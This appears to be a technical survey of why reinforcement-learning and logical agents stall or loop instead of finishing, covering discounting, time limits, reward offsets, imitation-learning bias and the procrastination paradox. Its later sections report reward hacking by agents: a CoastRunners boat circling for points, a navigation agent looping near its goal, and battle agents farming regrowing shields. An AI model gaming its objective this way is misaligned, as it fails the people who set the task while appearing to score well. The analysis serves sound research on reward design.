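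Delay is attractive in the wine example because the wine improves with time. In the effort example, delay is a side effect of choosing cheaper, less reliable attempts. Time itself brings no benefit there, and an agent that could leave state 1 at once for free would have nothing to gain by staying. The wine drinker has only two actions but infinitely many states, because the state must include the wine's age, which has no upper limit. The effort example has two states besides the goal and infinitely many actions. With finitely many states and actions, and a finite J*, some proper policy always attains the best finishing cost.

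*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a harsher version. Donald Trump is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Since Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, he accepts. The next evening God offers two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and Trump accepts again. He takes the deal every time and so spends eternity in Hell.

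If a day in Hell costs 1 and a day in Heaven costs −1, each deal costs 1 but lowers the cost of finishing by 2. Stopping after n deals therefore has a total cost of −n, while never stopping has an infinite cost. So a positive cost for every step of delay does not always prevent endless postponement.

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that people make decisions one at a time, so a rule about the whole pattern would give no one a reason to act differently on any particular evening. They therefore reject the suggestion that each decision is rational but the whole pattern is irrational. They also consider it ad hoc to exclude infinite cases from decision theory. Their own account relies on the difference between making infinitely many decisions one after another and making them all at once. They argue that being able to make binding commitments can save a rational agent from a sure loss.

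Commitment would also help in the effort example. An agent that commits to u = 0.0001 from the start will finish with a cost of −0.99, whereas an agent that chooses afresh at each step, trusting that it will still obtain −1 later, never finishes. But there is no best u to commit to, since a smaller one would always be better.

Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, later argued that rational choice can't require the best plan, because in realistic settings there usually isn't one. Suppose an office robot can deliver a document to either of two offices. Whichever delivery is better on its own, the robot can form a better plan by combining the other delivery with a useful errand, such as recharging its battery. It can then improve on that plan by adding errands to the first delivery, and so on without end. If rationality required an optimal plan, the robot could not rationally adopt any plan, which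 Pollock considers absurd.

Pollock instead compares the plans the agent has constructed, judging each by its effect on everything else the agent intends to do. Under this rule, someone who has thought only of drinking the wine today can drink it, since that is better than doing nothing. But the agent must still choose the better of two available plans, so someone who thinks each day of waiting one more day would go on waiting.

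### The procrastination paradox

In the procrastination paradox, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2013, an agent postpones a task even though delay brings no benefit. In the version given in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), an agent wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it runs the same program at the next step and faces the same choice.

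The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that the button will eventually be pressed. It concludes that the goal will be achieved either way, so it is safe to do nothing now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares build a formal version in which the agent presses the button by default and does something else only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. To prove that waiting is acceptable, the agent has to trust the proofs that its future self will rely on. We could grant this trust with an axiom that whatever the agent's theory can prove is true.

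The problem comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a theory proves that a particular statement is true if provable, it also proves the statement itself. An agent with the axiom can therefore prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing, whether or not that is true. By a related theorem of Gödel's, a theory that contains the full axiom is inconsistent.

If the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, without the trust axiom, it can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button. But it also can't justify harmless changes to its own program. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle and conclude that a solution must not bring back the paradox.

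One partial solution uses a series of theories, where an agent using one theory trusts only the theory below it. An agent that starts seven levels above ZFC can justify seven rewrites of itself, so it could put off pressing the button at most seven times. A comment on the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* makes the general point that the agent's argument has an inductive step but no base case. The argument therefore fails only if the succession of agents never ends; otherwise, the button gets pressed.

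Another partial solution allows unlimited rewrites, but the agent can trust its successors only on claims that could be refuted in a finite time, such as "the AI does not destroy the world up to time t" for every t. The claim that someone will eventually press the button does not qualify, because the press could always come later.

In the notation of stochastic shortest paths, waiting costs 0 and pressing costs −1, so J = min(J, −1). This is the depot problem with a payment for delivery. At the correct value of −1, waiting ties with pressing, and the agent's test accepts a tie. Unlike the effort and wine examples, this problem has an optimal policy that finishes, by pressing the button at once. The agent stalls because it waits at every step on the assumption that it will press the button later.

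A small cost for each delay would break the tie for the delivery robot. It would not help the logical agent with the trust axiom, because that agent can prove that waiting is at least as good even when it isn't. Fallenstein and Soares report almost the same paradox outside formal proofs, in a system based on probabilities that was designed to get around the Löbian obstacle.

### Stalling because of an inaccurate model

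So far the agent has known the exact transition probabilities. In practice it often has to estimate them from data, and a small error can make it seem that waiting will eventually lead to the goal when it never will.

Suppose waiting at the depot costs 0.001 per step and delivery costs 10. The classical conditions hold and delivery is optimal. But the robot's model wrongly includes a 0.001 probability, at each step of waiting, that a colleague will collect the parcel, when in fact no one ever comes. Under this model, always waiting finishes after 1,000 steps on average and costs 1, so the robot waits. It will wait for ever unless it revises the model. If waiting cost 0.1 per step, the robot would deliver the parcel despite the same mistake, because waiting would appear to cost 100.

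Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, state a general result of this kind, known as a simulation lemma. Let c > 0 be the smallest cost of any step before the goal, and let V′ be a policy's largest cost-to-go in the estimated model. Let η be the largest error in the transition probabilities for any state and action, adding up the errors over all possible next states. If the policy is proper in the model and ηV′ is small enough compared with c, it is also proper in reality, and its true cost-to-go differs from the estimate by at most

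7ηV′²/c.

The paper gives the condition as ηV′ ≤ 2c, but the robot example shows that the inequality must be strict. If the model gives a probability q of collection, the policy of always waiting has V′ = c/q. The error is η = 2q, because the model assigns q too much to collection and q too little to staying at the depot. So ηV′ = 2c for any q, yet the policy never finishes.

The accuracy the lemma requires depends on the smallest cost, c. For a policy with V′ = 10 and c = 0.1, η must be at most 1/7,000 to keep the error in the policy's cost below 1. If c = 0.001, η must be at most 1/700,000. As c approaches zero, the lemma requires a perfect model.

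Tarbouriech and colleagues contrast this with problems that scale down later rewards by a discount factor γ. There the error is at most of the order of η/(1 − γ)², for any policy. The designer knows γ in advance, and γ determines how far ahead the agent has to look. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the relevant length is the expected time to reach the goal. The agent doesn't know this time beforehand, and it could be as long as V′/c.

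It is therefore risky to estimate the probabilities, solve the estimated problem and use the resulting policy. Tarbouriech and colleagues point out that the estimated problem may not even have a proper optimal policy. Their algorithm instead solves the most favourable model consistent with the data, and collects more data until the resulting costs are small enough to trust.

### How many samples an agent needs

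Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, ask how many observations any learner needs. The learner knows the costs but not the transition probabilities. It can try any action in any state as often as it likes, and each try is one sample. It must then commit to a policy whose cost-to-go is within ε of the best proper policy's, with high probability. For the hardest problems of a given size, they prove that the number of samples must be at least of the order of

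Ω(S·A·B³/(c·ε²)),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, B the largest cost-to-go under the best proper policy, and c the smallest cost of a step. The symbol Ω means that the formula is a lower bound up to a constant factor. Halving c doubles the number of samples.

The proof uses an agent choosing between quick and slow ways of finishing. For example, a quick action might cost 1 per try and succeed about one time in ten, while each of several slow actions costs 0.01 per try and succeeds about one time in a thousand. Finishing with any one of these actions costs about 10 on average. To find out whether a slow action is slightly better than it looks, the learner has to see it succeed many times, and each success takes about 1,000 samples. It has to do this for every slow action, even if the quick one turns out to be best.

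When c = 0, sometimes no finite number of samples is enough. Chen and colleagues prove this with a problem that has two states besides the goal. In the starting state, the agent can wait for free or go to the goal at a cost of 1/2. In the other state, every action leads to the goal at a cost of 1. As far as the learner can observe, waiting always leaves it where it is.

Suppose the learner stops after n samples. Two other problems look almost the same:

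| Problem | What waiting does | Best choice at the start | Loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trap | Leads to the other state with probability 1/n | Go to the goal, at a cost of 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hidden shortcut | Leads to the goal with probability 1/n | Wait, at a cost of 0 | 1/2 |

If the learner spends all n samples on waiting, it still has about a 37% chance of never seeing the rare move, since (1 − 1/n)ⁿ is close to 0.37 for large n. It is then wrong in the problem with the trap if it decides to wait, and wrong in the problem with the shortcut if it decides to go. A larger n doesn't help, because the rare move could be rarer still. The learner can never be sure whether waiting is an endless loop or slow progress, or therefore whether "always wait" is proper.

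Prior knowledge can make the problem learnable. Chen and colleagues show that if the learner knows the best proper policy takes at most T steps on average, T can replace B/c in the bound whenever T is smaller. The number of samples is then finite even if c = 0.

The difficulty also depends on what the learner must achieve. Much of the earlier research measured regret, the extra cost a learner incurs over many episodes compared with the best proper policy. Chen and colleagues note that some algorithms keep regret bounded even when c = 0, because they can change policy mid-episode and never have to commit to one.

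The depot example shows how an agent's delay can grow without its total cost growing. Suppose the robot assumes the highest probability of collection consistent with its experience, using a standard 95% limit. After n waits without a collection, that probability is about 3/n, so the robot estimates that waiting for a collection will cost cn/3, where c is the cost of each wait. It delivers once this estimate exceeds the delivery cost of 10, which happens when n is about 30/c. With c = 0.1 it waits 300 times, and with c = 0.001 it waits 30,000 times, but the waiting costs 30 in total either way. If waiting is free, the estimate stays at zero and the robot never delivers.

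Learning is harder still if the agent can't try any action in any state, but must continue from whatever state its last action led to. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed can then grow exponentially, at least in proportion to A^min(B, S−3)/ε, with B rounded down. With four actions, B = 10 and at least 13 states, the numerator is about a million. This happens because the learner may rarely reach some states where a wrong policy could have an extremely high cost.

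An emergency exit that leads from any state to the goal at a fixed cost J makes efficient learning possible when c is positive. The lower bound then has no exponential term, only an additional term of J/ε. But unless the learner knows an upper bound on the best policy's travel time, the number of samples needed still grows without limit as c approaches zero.

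## How do discounting, time limits and the value of an ending change the incentive to finish?

Discounting and time limits both cap the total cost of never finishing, so an agent may stall even when every step of waiting has a cost. Without either, the delivery robot will deliver if waiting has any positive cost. Most learning agents have a discount factor, a time limit or both. Their episodes also have an ending value, which is the reward or cost of ending. This value is often zero by default, but it determines whether a reward for each step makes finishing more or less attractive.

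### Discounting

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a cost k steps from now counts only γᵏ times as much as the same cost now. If waiting costs a per step, waiting for ever costs

a + γa + γ²a + … = a/(1 − γ).

Delivering at once costs b, so the robot waits for ever when

a < (1 − γ)b.

With b = 10 and the common choice of γ = 0.99, waiting for ever costs less than delivering if the waiting cost is below 0.1 per step. At 0.05 per step, for example, waiting for ever has a total discounted cost of 5, while delivering costs 10.

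The robot gains nothing by waiting a while and then delivering. The cost of waiting N steps first is

(1 − γᴺ) × a/(1 − γ) + γᴺ × b,

which is a weighted average of the cost of never delivering and the cost of delivering now. An average can't be lower than both, so one of the two extremes is always best.

With discounting, the robot is more likely to stall when the customer is farther away. A journey of n moves that cost 1 each has a discounted cost of (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so the robot stalls when a, the waiting cost per step, is below 1 − γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.1 for ten moves, 0.63 for a hundred and 0.99 for five hundred. If the customer is far enough away, the robot stays at the depot whenever waiting is even slightly cheaper than moving. Discounting also reduces the value of a payment on arrival. If the customer pays 150 for a trip of a hundred moves, the robot makes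 a profit of 50 without discounting. With γ = 0.99, the payment is worth about 55 and the moves cost about 63, so a robot that can wait for free does better by staying at the depot.

In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) study problems without chance in which an agent can reach the goal at finite cost but can also go round a cycle that avoids it. They prove that, for some positive step costs and some discount factor, the best discounted policy never reaches the goal. Their example is a row of six states, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. The agent moves left or right, a move from state x costs x + 1, and moving left from state 0 leaves the agent there. Walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step for ever.

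The agent stays when the discounted cost of staying forever, 1/(1 − γ), is less than the discounted cost of the walk. This happens for any γ below about 0.916. At γ = 0.9, staying costs 10 and walking costs about 11.4. An agent that starts in state 2 still finishes, because from there finishing costs less than turning back.

A designer could avoid the problem by choosing γ close enough to 1, but how close depends on the task's costs and distances. Georgiev and colleagues therefore object to treating γ as something the designer can choose freely, and recommend minimising real costs such as time or energy up to a definite end.

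Discounting removes the tie that could leave the robot waiting for ever when waiting was free and delivery earned 10. With γ = 0.99, delivering one step later is worth only 9.9. The Bellman equation for this problem, J = min(γJ, −10), has −10 as its only solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess. When delivery costs 10 and waiting is free, there is again only one solution, but it is 0 and the robot waits. Value iteration converges to 0 from any starting guess, so a lucky guess can no longer hide the flaw in that objective.

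Some designers minimise the average cost per step instead. Georgiev and colleagues analyse a robot that returns to its starting point after each success, collects a bonus and begins again. If our robot needs ten moves of cost 1 for each delivery and gets no bonus, delivering costs an average of 1 per step, while waiting costs 0.1. Delivering has the lower average cost only if the bonus exceeds 9 per delivery. In problems with several routes, a badly chosen bonus can also make the wrong route optimal.

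### Time limits

Now suppose there is no discounting, but the episode stops after T steps at no further cost. Waiting until the cut-off costs aT, so the robot stalls when

aT < b.

A time limit of T steps gives the same threshold as a discount factor of 1 − 1/T.

| Discount factor | Time limit with the same threshold | Robot stalls if waiting costs less than (b = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1 |
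| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.01 |
| 1 | None | 0 |

Under discounting, the robot faces the same choice at every step, but under a time limit its choice depends on how many steps are left. With a waiting cost of 0.1 per step and a limit of 1,000 steps, the robot delivers a parcel that is there from the start, because ignoring it would cost 100. If the parcel arrives with 60 steps left, ignoring it costs only 6, so the robot leaves it at the depot.

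In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained an agent that does this. On a small grid, one corner gives a reward of 50 and the opposite corner gives 20. Each move carries a penalty of 1, staying put carries none, and an episode lasts at most three steps. An agent that receives the remaining time as input moves to the nearest rewarded corner if it can get there in time and otherwise stays where it is.

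Whether this counts as a failure depends on why the limit exists. If the task really ends after three steps, a walk that can't reach the goal in time is wasted effort, so the agent is right to stay put. Often, though, the programmer wants the agent to finish however long it takes, and interrupts episodes only to give it practice from many starting points. The limit is then part of the training procedure but not of the task.

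### Does a cut-off count as an end?

A learning agent usually updates its estimate for a state by adding the cost of the latest step to its estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping. At a true end nothing follows, so the agent counts only the latest step. At a cut-off that exists only in training, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated cost of what would have followed:

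- True end: new estimate = g.
- Interruption: new estimate = g + γJ(y).

Here g is the cost of the last step and J(y) is the estimated cost from the state y where the episode stopped.

This choice can determine whether the delivery robot stalls. Suppose waiting costs 0.1 per step, training episodes last 50 steps, and the robot can't see a clock and doesn't discount. If it always waits, one wait in 50 ends the episode. When the program treats this as a true end, the robot's estimated cost of waiting, J, settles where J = 0.1 + (49/50)J, so J = 5. Delivery costs 10, so the robot waits, even though waiting has no 50-step limit outside training. If the program instead adds the estimated cost of continuing after the time limit, the estimate for waiting grows by 0.1 with each update until it exceeds 10, and the robot delivers.

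Treating an interruption as a real ending doesn't always lead to stalling. On the three-step grid, an agent that wasn't told how much time remained headed for the nearest corner with a reward, even when it had too little time to get there. Most of its updates carried values over from neighbouring squares, so rewards that it couldn't reach still seemed available. When Pardo and colleagues treated the cut-offs as interruptions, the agent headed for the corner with the largest reward.

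An agent stalled in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. Trained without a clock and without discounting, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. Another Hopper agent practised only in 200-step episodes, but its program treated each cut-off as an interruption, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Treating cut-offs this way also helped in a grid where every step cost 1 and training stopped after 200 steps, and agents that reused stored experience learned much faster there.

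Gymnasium, a standard library of test environments, now makes the distinction explicit. Its documentation page *Handling Time Limits* explains that older versions signalled the end of an episode with a single flag, "done". Many programs used this flag to decide whether to bootstrap, so they set the future value to zero at every time limit. Since version 0.26, the library has reported "termination" (success, failure and limits that belong to the task) separately from "truncation" (outside interruptions). The programmer still has to decide whether a given limit belongs to the task.

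*Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies an error in how some agents account for episodes that end in failure. These agents learn to reach goals by comparing the states likely to follow each action. The standard method ignores the part of the future that a failure removes, so it overestimates the value of risky actions. Correcting for this made simulated robots survive longer and reach more goals. The correction does not cover episodes interrupted by a time limit, which the paper leaves to future work.

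### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a programmer adds a constant C to the reward for every step, without discounting. An episode of T steps then earns CT more. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. If the agent controls the episode's length, the ranking can reverse. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to textbook exercises, gives the example of an agent that would rather stay in a maze than leave it.

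The table shows a maze where each step originally earns −1 and the programmer adds 2.

| Policy | Steps | Original total | Total after adding 2 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short way out | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Long way out | 8 | −8 | 8 |
| Wander until a cut-off at 100 steps | 100 | −100 | 100 |

The change swaps the best and worst policies, even though every step still earns the same amount as every other step.

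With discounting, we can see where the change comes from. Adding C to each of the T steps before the end adds

C/(1 − γ) − γᵀ × C/(1 − γ)

to the total. The first part is the same for every policy. The second is what the agent would owe if it had to pay C/(1 − γ) on arrival. So adding C to every step has the same effect on the agent's choices as leaving the rewards alone and charging C/(1 − γ) for finishing. With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the charge is 100. If the programmer also pays C at every step after the end, the charge disappears and the original ranking returns.

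In tasks that never end, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, because the agent receives the constant at every step whatever it does. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) recommends subtracting the average reward from every reward in such tasks, because this makes learning faster. In one of its examples, the value of a state rises from 6.15 to 101.01 when γ goes from 0.8 to 0.99, but after the subtraction it stays close to 1. In the maze, the same subtraction would remove the incentive to finish. If every move earns −1, the average reward is also −1, and subtracting it makes every move worth zero, so the agent gets the same total whether it leaves quickly, leaves slowly or wanders for ever.

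Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide a learner, carries a similar risk. In the standard safe form, the programmer gives each state x a potential Φ(x) and adds γΦ(y) − Φ(x) for a move from x to y. Over an episode of T moves, the discounted additions cancel except for the first and last terms, leaving γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, in episodes that end, the last term must not depend on the agent's actions. Programmers usually ensure this by setting Φ to zero at every ending. A constant bonus C per move breaks this condition because it is equivalent to shaping with Φ = −C/(1 − γ) everywhere, including the end.

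Language models now write reward functions, and they can easily repeat this mistake. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that the bonuses they propose may not satisfy the condition, and that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. Giving the bonus only once for each milestone stops it from accumulating, though it can still change which route the agent prefers.

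### Rewards learned from an expert

In imitation learning, an agent learns from demonstrations instead of a written reward. Many methods are adversarial and train the agent against a discriminator, a program that estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. A formula converts D into a reward, which is higher when the agent's actions look more like the expert's. The choice of formula can make every reward positive or every reward negative, regardless of the demonstrations.

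| Formula | Sign | Reward if D is always 0.5 | Effect when the ending is worth zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | 0.69 | The agent prolongs the episode |
| log D | Always negative | −0.69 | The agent ends the episode early |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 0 | Depends on the discriminator |

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced both effects to the value assigned to the ending, which earlier methods had implicitly set to zero. They note that work on reward shaping had described the looping in 1999. In their smallest example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator takes the same route but steps back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. With the always-positive formula, a fully trained discriminator and base-10 logarithms, the move from 1 to 2 earns about 0.30, the move to the goal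 about 0.48, and the step back roughly nothing. At γ = 0.99 the expert's route is worth 0.77 and the detour 1.06, because the imitator collects the reward for the first move twice.

Their experiments show how much an agent can achieve from the sign of the reward alone. They gave a Hopper agent a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. Hopper's episode ends when the robot falls, so the agent earned more by staying upright, which happened to be most of the task. Without any demonstrations, it scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent that copied the expert's actions directly.

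A simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. Kostrikov and colleagues supplied 600 human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, but the same bias made the agent with always-positive rewards fail completely.

Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the end. They add a marker that tells the discriminator when an episode is over, and let it judge whether the expert would have been there. If that state earns r per step, the ending is worth

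γr/(1 − γ)

on top of the last step's reward. Finishing then no longer means giving up a stream of positive rewards or escaping a stream of negative ones. With this change the arm quickly learned the tasks. The change also helped agents that used the formula with both signs. Early in training a discriminator can easily tell a clumsy agent from an expert, so most of the rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode.

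### Several kinds of ending

When stalling costs more than finishing, a cost-minimising agent will end its task in whichever way costs least, whether or not that reaches the goal. Suppose the delivery robot could also end its job by dropping the parcel in a canal at a cost of 2. If the waiting cost were high enough to rule out stalling, the robot would finish promptly, but the customer would never get the parcel. The theory of proper policies guarantees arrival at some final state, so it helps the designer only if every final state is a success or has a cost that reflects the failure.

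Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, studied this case and called the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. They first worked out when looping pays under an ideal discriminator that gives R for an expert action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and earn R. Or it can alternate between wrong and right actions for ever, which is worth

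γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

Looping is at least as good as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or when γ is about 0.618 or more. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 50 times as much as finishing. If a wrong action earns −R instead of 0, the loop is worth −R/(1 + γ), so the agent finishes for any γ.

They then trained agents on five gridworlds. In two, the episode ends only at the goal. In the other three, it can also end in failure if the agent opens a door of the wrong colour, opens two doors in the wrong order, or steps into lava. The table gives the share of successful runs.

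| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Choose the red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Always negative, untrained discriminator | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned ending value | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Both signs ("neutral") | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

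The always-positive agents ran until the time limit in every environment. In the empty room, agents given a constant penalty scored perfectly without any information about the expert. Learning an ending value worked less well when there were several endings. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the single state that follows every ending, which has the same value after failure as after success. With four doors to choose from, the score was 0.26, about what an agent would get by opening one at random.

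Each figure comes from 60 runs, 20 for each of three trained agents, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.97 is only two or three runs. Jena and colleagues also used their own version of the 2018 method, which learns only from fresh experience, and this may explain some of its poor results. In arguing for neutral rewards, they assume that the discriminator rewards and punishes equally. But Kostrikov and colleagues saw mostly negative rewards early in training with the same formula, so a formula that can give both positive and negative rewards doesn't necessarily balance them.

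### Testing for the bias

A biased method can look excellent if the tests favour its bias. *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks by Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), checks for this with a pair of tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or end the episode early by leaving from the second state. In one task every step earns 1, so the agent should stay, and in the other every step earns −1, so it should leave.

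Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL, the best-known adversarial method, with 15 random seeds each. Two of them matched the expert on tasks where the agent should stay, but did worse than random actions on tasks where it should leave. The third showed the opposite pattern. A researcher who tested only one implementation on one kind of task could therefore have concluded either that GAIL matches the expert or that it does worse than random.

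They found a different fault in a program that learns rewards by comparing pairs of clips. The clips were of equal length and every step in a task earns the same amount, so all the clips were worth the same and the comparisons gave no information about whether to stay or leave. The program kept its random initial reward, and its agents ranged from expert to no better than chance.

One of the GAIL implementations biased towards staying came from a software library called imitation. Its documentation now recommends episodes of fixed length, because when the length varies, an agent can solve two popular tests, MountainCar and CartPole, by learning only whether rewards are positive or negative. By default, the library stops with an error if someone trains an adversarial method on episodes of varying length. Learning a value for the ending doesn't solve this problem, because it lets every method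 exploit the information in the ending equally well.

Fixing the episode length is not always practical. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for better formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. The search started from four existing formulas, including always-positive and always-negative ones. The team followed earlier practice in fixing episodes at 1,000 steps for simulated robots, but let the length vary for a set of small arcade games because fixing it made performance much worse.

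In robotics, an episode often has to end when the robot succeeds, so finishing still cuts off any future reward. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, warn that positive learned rewards therefore give a robot a reason to "stay alive" and never complete its task. They subtract the highest reward found in the demonstrations from every reward and clip the result, so that all rewards are negative. Their method raised a large pretrained model's success rate on a simulated threading task from 14% to 92%. They did not test the effect of the sign separately, so we don't know how much the shift contributed to the gain.

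Negative rewards suit these tasks because success ends the episode, so an agent has to succeed to stop accumulating penalties. The discounting threshold still applies, however. After the shift, the steps that look most like the expert's cost almost nothing, and a robot that could repeat them without finishing would do so if each one cost less than (1 − γ) times the cost of completing the task.

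## Which game-playing and robotic agents have looped or stalled, and does the theory explain them?

Researchers have described many agents that circled, waited or paused instead of finishing. Their behaviour looks similar but has different causes. The delivery robot, for example, might stay at the depot because waiting costs less than delivering, because it never learned that delivering costs less, or because its program treats a cut-off in training as the end of the job. The theory of proper and improper policies explains the robot's behaviour only if waiting costs less.

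### Three questions to ask about a stalled agent

1. **Objective:** was never finishing optimal under the written objective, including any discount factor and time limit?
2. **Training:** did some finishing policy score higher, and did training fail to find it?
3. **Code:** did the program mishandle the ending, so that the agent learned from something other than the written objective?

If we know the rewards, we can calculate whether the objective favours looping. Suppose a loop earns g per step, while finishing earns F once and nothing afterwards. With no discounting and no time limit, the loop is better for any positive g, because its average cost per step is negative. With a discount factor γ, the loop is better when g/(1 − γ) exceeds F, and with T steps left, it is better when gT exceeds F, as for the delivery robot.

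An agent can sometimes collect the rewards for both looping and finishing. If it doesn't discount future rewards and can tell how much time is left, its best plan may be to loop until the last moment and then finish.

When an agent's reward is unpublished, we can look for the cause of stalling by seeing what stops it. If the objective causes the stalling, better training makes it more common, and the designer has to change the reward. If the cause is poor training, better exploration should end the stalling under the same reward. If the cause is a bug, fixing the code should end it. An agent can also stall for more than one of these reasons.

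### Loops that earn more than finishing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

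OpenAI doesn't give the points per target or the length of a run, so we can't calculate the gain per step. But it reports that circling scored more than an agent could get by completing the course normally, which would put the objective at fault. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) agree in *Specification gaming* that the points for targets changed the optimal policy to circling.

The comparison with human players is weaker evidence, because the players were trying to win the race, not to hit as many targets as possible. The result may also depend on the length of the run. If the boat scored at a steady rate, it reached the average human score five-sixths of the way through, so in a run much shorter than that it would have scored less than the humans. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a survey of surprising behaviour in AI systems, argue that the agent would probably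 not have circled for ever on a course without the lagoon.

*OVRL-v2* (Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) trained a navigation agent in simulated buildings to find the place where a given photograph was taken. The agent can move 0.25 metres forward, turn 30° left or right, or choose "stop", and it has at most 1,000 steps. Its reward function comes from earlier research. The agent gains 5 for stopping within 1 metre of the goal, and another 5 if it is also facing the right way. It gains 1 for each metre of progress towards the goal and loses 0.01 per step. Within 1 metre of the goal, it also gains a reward for turning towards the right direction, equal to the angle turned in radians, and loses the same amount for turning back. Farther out, turning has no effect on the reward beyond the step penalty.

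The agent learned to enter the 1-metre circle, turn towards the goal, leave the circle, turn back without penalty and enter again, never choosing "stop". Yadav and colleagues don't report the reward for each round of this loop, so the table estimates it from their constants. The estimate assumes that the angle depends only on which way the agent faces and that each round includes two half-turns. The table also shows the effect of their corrected reward, which sets the angle to its maximum, π, whenever the agent is outside the circle.

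| Part of the loop | Steps | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the goal inside the circle | 6 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Step out | 1 | −0.25 | −3.39 |
| Turn back outside the circle | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Step in | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Step penalties | – | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Whole loop | 14 | 3.00 | −0.14 |

Under the original reward, the loop earns about 0.21 per step, while stopping correctly earns 10 once. The looping agent's total reward passes 10 in the fourth round, and 1,000 steps allow 71 rounds, worth about 213. With discounting, looping forever is better than stopping if γ is above about 0.98. Yadav and colleagues don't give their discount factor, but at the common value of 0.99 the loop is worth about 20. So the objective is very probably at fault. The penalty of 0.01 per step, meant to encourage speed, would need to be more than 20 times as large to make looping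 lose reward.

The training record supports this explanation. After about 300 million steps, the agent's reward rose sharply while its success rate fell. The corrected reward is a form of potential-based shaping, under which the agent loses everything it earned by turning as soon as it steps out of the circle. The agent trained with this reward didn't loop, and its best success rate was 82.0%, compared with 76.5% for the looping agent. Looping may have done more harm than this gap shows, because Yadav and colleagues report each agent's best success rate, and the looping agent may have reached its best before the worst of the looping.

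In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test of teamwork in a battle game, agents earned a reward for damaging an enemy's health or shields, and some enemies' shields regrow. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents spared units they could have killed, let the shields recover and then damaged the shields again. If a unit has h points of health and s points of shield, killing it at once earns h + s for damage. Letting the shield regrow fully k times first earns h + s + ks. The agent can still kill the unit afterwards, so it always gains by postponing the kill once more, like the delivery robot that earns a credit for each step of waiting.

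In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the usual account, under an early version of the reward, the agent gained reward for riding towards the goal but lost none for riding away, and it rode in circles near its starting point.

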